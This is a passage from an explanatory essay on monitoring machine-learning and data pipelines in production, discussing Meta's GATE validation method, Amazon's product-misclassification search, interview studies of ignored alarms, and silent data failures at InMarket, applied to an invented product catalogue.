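| Precision of the best new method when it catches 90% of failed days, compared with the baseline | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Average precision over all alarm limits, compared with the baseline | 2.3 times | 0.9 times |

The reported 2.1-fold improvement is the average of 2.9 for the first system and 1.3 for the second. The second system failed so often that raising an alarm every day would have been right 44% to 59% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Averaged over all alarm limits, the baseline did slightly better on the second system. The researchers consider the first system more typical of Meta.

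The first system's data cover about 30 days, so it had about ten failed days under the mildest definition and five under the strictest. Catching 90% of five days means catching all five, so one unusual day could change the result considerably. The researchers also found the alarm limit that catches 90% by looking at which days had failed, but an engineer has to set the limit beforehand. The data come from one summer month and include no days like Christmas or Black Friday, although the researchers designed the method partly to avoid false alarms on such days.

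The third sign of failure, a drop in clicks, may come from users rather than the data. On a day of major news, people might click less even though every field is correct. Engineers at Meta still want to know about such a day, and retraining may be the right response. But an alarm that counts as correct in this study doesn't always point to a broken field.

Shankar and colleagues found that the KS test raised many false alarms. They explain that outliers in 1% of rows may produce a large KS statistic while barely affecting the model's performance. The standard test can't behave this way, because changing 1% of the rows changes the cumulative share at any value by at most 0.01. Their version compared 99 percentiles of each field. If it took the largest difference between the percentile values themselves, a few extreme values at the top could dominate the result. Their finding is therefore weak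 evidence against the standard test, which has the separate problem of flagging trivial differences in large batches.

The most useful example in the GATE paper is a drop in a system's performance that nobody had explained after several days. The model had more than 10,000 fields, and most had at least one unusual statistic, so a list of unusual fields was no help. GATE also ranks groups of related fields. Many fields in the top group concerned audio, and the cause turned out to be an audio bug. A scraping company could group its checks by shop in the same way. If a redesign broke the price, brand and title at one shop, the engineer would get one alarm with the shop's name.

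GATE's alarms also looked random during its first week, because there were too few earlier days for comparison. The researchers suggest simpler checks for that week, such as a limit on missing values. The same would apply whenever the invented company added a shop.

In this study, the same people built and evaluated the system, as is usual in company papers. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Meta did not allow them to describe the fields. The abstract of the conference version, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), identifies the company only as "our large tech company". Companies also have little reason to publish results about a monitor that failed. IBM's study is a partial exception because Eck and colleagues published a negative result about their own drift tests.

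### Amazon's search for misclassified products

Amazon's system for finding misclassified products comes closest to the invented company's task. Amazon classifies products to calculate sales tax, for example, or to mark goods that can't travel by air or that children may not buy. With billions of products and thousands of such tasks, it has quadrillions of answers to check. Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Proactive and Automatic Detection of Product Misclassifications at Massive Scale*.

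1. Five cheap models collect suspicious answers. One looks for products that differ only in size or colour but have different categories. Another compares each product with others that have similar names and pictures. The other three compare related tasks, or predict an answer from a product's answers elsewhere.
2. A more expensive model, trained on errors that people have labelled across all tasks, decides which suspicious answers are really wrong. It uses information that the original classifiers did not have.
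3. For each task, people check a sample of these decisions. If at least, say, 95% are right, the system corrects the rest automatically. If not, the researchers retrain the expensive model with the new labels and repeat the check.

The cheap models need no labels, and the people who check samples need to label only a small share of the products. For the invented catalogue, the first comparison could be across shops. If the classifier puts a phone case from the shop with prices in cents among laptops, but the same case from another shop among phone accessories, at least one answer is wrong. The second comparison could catch walking pads (change A), since their pictures resemble those of treadmills even if the classifier has put them in footwear. Neither comparison would catch change D, because the old model still classifies every smart ring as jewellery and all the answers agree.

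Amazon tested the system on part of its own data. The checking cost less than 10% as much as the classification. Jiang and colleagues estimate that one person would need many thousands of years to find the same errors by hand and 14.6 years to review and correct them. They do not give the number of errors, but a person correcting one product a minute for 1,700 hours a year would correct about 1.5 million in 14.6 years.

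The 95% is an example of the precision a task must reach before the system may correct errors automatically, not a measured result. At exactly 95% precision, about 75,000 of 1.5 million corrections would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The two-page paper includes no estimate of how many errors the system missed, and an answer that none of the five cheap models flags is not reviewed further.

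The system searches for errors of any age, so it isn't a drift detector. A company could turn it into one by counting confirmed errors every week, but the count would be hard to interpret because it also rises when the search improves. Using one fixed version of the search for the weekly count and the improved version for corrections would avoid this.

### Which alarms engineers ignore

Interviews can show what happens after an alarm goes off. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* draws on eight interview studies with 126 participants, seven surveys with 720, two focus-group studies with 67 and a workshop with 30. From these, the methods papers and vendors' pages, the reviewers compiled a list of 19 obstacles. They counted how many sources report each one as a problem and how many offer some help with it.

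| Obstacle | Sources that report it | Sources that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Right answers that arrive late or never | 15 | 8 |
| Alarm limits and false alarms | 15 | 19 |
| Connecting technical measures with business results | 10 | 3 |
| Telling drift from ordinary variation | 9 | 18 |

Twice as many sources offer help with drift detection as complain about it, while a third as many offer help with organisational problems as complain about them. Researchers and vendors apparently find it easier to build drift tests than to settle who should respond to drift. The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, is the difficulty of tracing a fault to the component that caused it. These are counts of sources and don't measure how often engineers meet each problem.

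Engineers in several of the studies, including *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) by Shankar, Garcia and others, complained about false alarms and poorly prioritized alerts. The reviewers blame badly chosen metrics and thresholds. They warn that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more investigation work without improving the response.

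Most of the engineers who muted Meta's first alarm on missing values had preferred one limit for all fields, because setting limits one by one was too much work. But the right limit varied from dataset to dataset. If only one field in 1,000 crosses the limit by chance on a given day, 20,000 fields produce 20 false notifications a day. Some engineers spent months adjusting the limits and got better alarms, but they eventually gave up the method too. Before the project, engineers had said that an alarm system must catch a minimum share of failures. They stopped reading alarms when precision was low, although they had not asked for a minimum precision.

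How often companies retrain a model depends partly on how soon they learn the correct answers. Instagram soon learns whether someone clicked, and Meta retrains its models every few hours or days. IBM's sales models predict average sales over the next seven days, so Eck and colleagues could calculate a forecast's error only a week later. IBM's data scientists retrain these models every month, so a fault on the first day of the month would show up in the measured error on about the eighth, a quarter of the way through the model's use. ING also retrained monthly, and Insee, which labels data by hand, proposed retraining twice a year.

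IBM's team wanted to retrain models when changes in the data made it necessary, instead of every month, because one data scientist looks after many models for several customers. The team's drift tests gave no basis for this change, at least in the few weeks it observed.

Some practitioners prefer to monitor for harm directly. In *Symptom-based Alerting for Machine Learning*, a talk based on more than 30 uses of machine learning, Weichbrodt (2023) recommends alarms on symptoms, which in software operations means the effects that users notice. For a product classifier, a symptom might be a rise in searches for treadmills that return nothing. These alarms don't go off for harmless changes, such as one shop putting "free delivery" in all its titles. But they go off only after users have been affected, and they give little help in finding the cause.

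Interviews are also biased. People remember dramatic faults and the alarms that annoyed them, and those who agree to an interview about monitoring probably care about it more than their colleagues do. But interviews are still better than logs for learning why staff ignore an alarm, because logs can't record their reasons.

### Eleven days of wrong counts at InMarket

InMarket, an American advertising company, collects data from phones about which advertisements people saw and clicked and where they went. Its clients decide how to spend their budgets partly on the basis of audience counts, the number of people in each target group. Arun, who was a senior data engineer there, reports in *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (September 2026) that these counts were 40% wrong for 11 days. The article does not give the date of the incident.

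An advertising network that supplied some of InMarket's data renamed a field in its records and added a new one without telling InMarket. InMarket's program used the old field to match the network's records to rows in another table. After the change, the values no longer matched and the counts fell sharply. The program still finished every day without an error, the results loaded normally and no alarm went off. A client eventually noticed that a campaign was performing badly, and the engineers traced the problem to the renamed field.

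The fault was in a data join and involved no learned model, so retraining would not have fixed it. A drift test for model inputs would have helped only if someone had run it on the counts.

The same thing could happen in the invented catalogue. Suppose the company joins its 10,000 daily offers to a table of shops by shop number, and a change to one scraper renames that field. The most common type of join drops rows without a match, so the 2,000 offers from that shop vanish and the program reports success with the remaining 8,000. Comparing row counts before and after the join would reveal the loss on the first day. Another type of join keeps unmatched rows but leaves their shop details blank, which an ordinary limit on missing values would catch.

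Arun's remedy is to compare incoming records with a registry of expected fields before any other processing, so that a renamed field shows up as one missing field and one unknown field. This works well for data that arrive with named fields. A scraper's table keeps the same columns even when the shop changes its page, so the equivalent check is whether the scraper's selectors still find anything.

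This test would not have caught a second incident at InMarket. The feed from the phones stopped, and the program processed an empty folder, wrote an empty result and marked the job as done. The monitoring checked only that a folder existed for each date. Three days of audience data were missing before a client, again the first to notice, saw zeros on a dashboard. Arun now also tracks the number and size of files, the hours since the last successful load, and the audience counts themselves.

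Engineers can usually rerun a broken join if they kept the raw records, but they can't recover data that never arrived, as with the cached pages in change C.

The 40% drop probably went unnoticed because nobody was comparing the daily counts. Arun argues instead that at billions of events a day, a drop of that size can pass for normal variation for days. But if daily counts normally vary by about 10% around their average, a 40% drop is four times the usual variation, and a simple comparison with the previous week would flag it at once. If they normally vary by 40%, clients could hardly have based budgets on them.

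Arun cites a 2023 survey by Monte Carlo, a company that sells monitoring tools, in which 68% of data teams said they needed four hours or more on average to detect a fault. Such averages include only faults that somebody found. Published incidents are an even more selective sample, because the fault also has to be bad enough to make a story. Suppose a client has a 10% chance each day of noticing a 40% error, and a 0.5% chance of noticing a 4% error. Within 90 days, clients would find nearly all the large errors but only 36% of the small ones. Known incidents would therefore make silent faults seem larger, rarer and shorter-lived than they are.

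Shoppers may be more likely to report an outdated price in a scraped catalogue when it is too low than when it is too high. Suppose a shopping assistant reads a smart ring's price from the stored copy. A shopper who sees 249 euros in the assistant and 299 euros in the shop may well complain. If the stored price is 299 euros and the shop now charges 249, the shopper may never click on the offer, so nobody learns of the mistake. A company that relied on complaints would then conclude that outdated prices are mostly too low. To measure both kinds of error, it can fetch a random sample of product pages every day and compare each price with the stored one.
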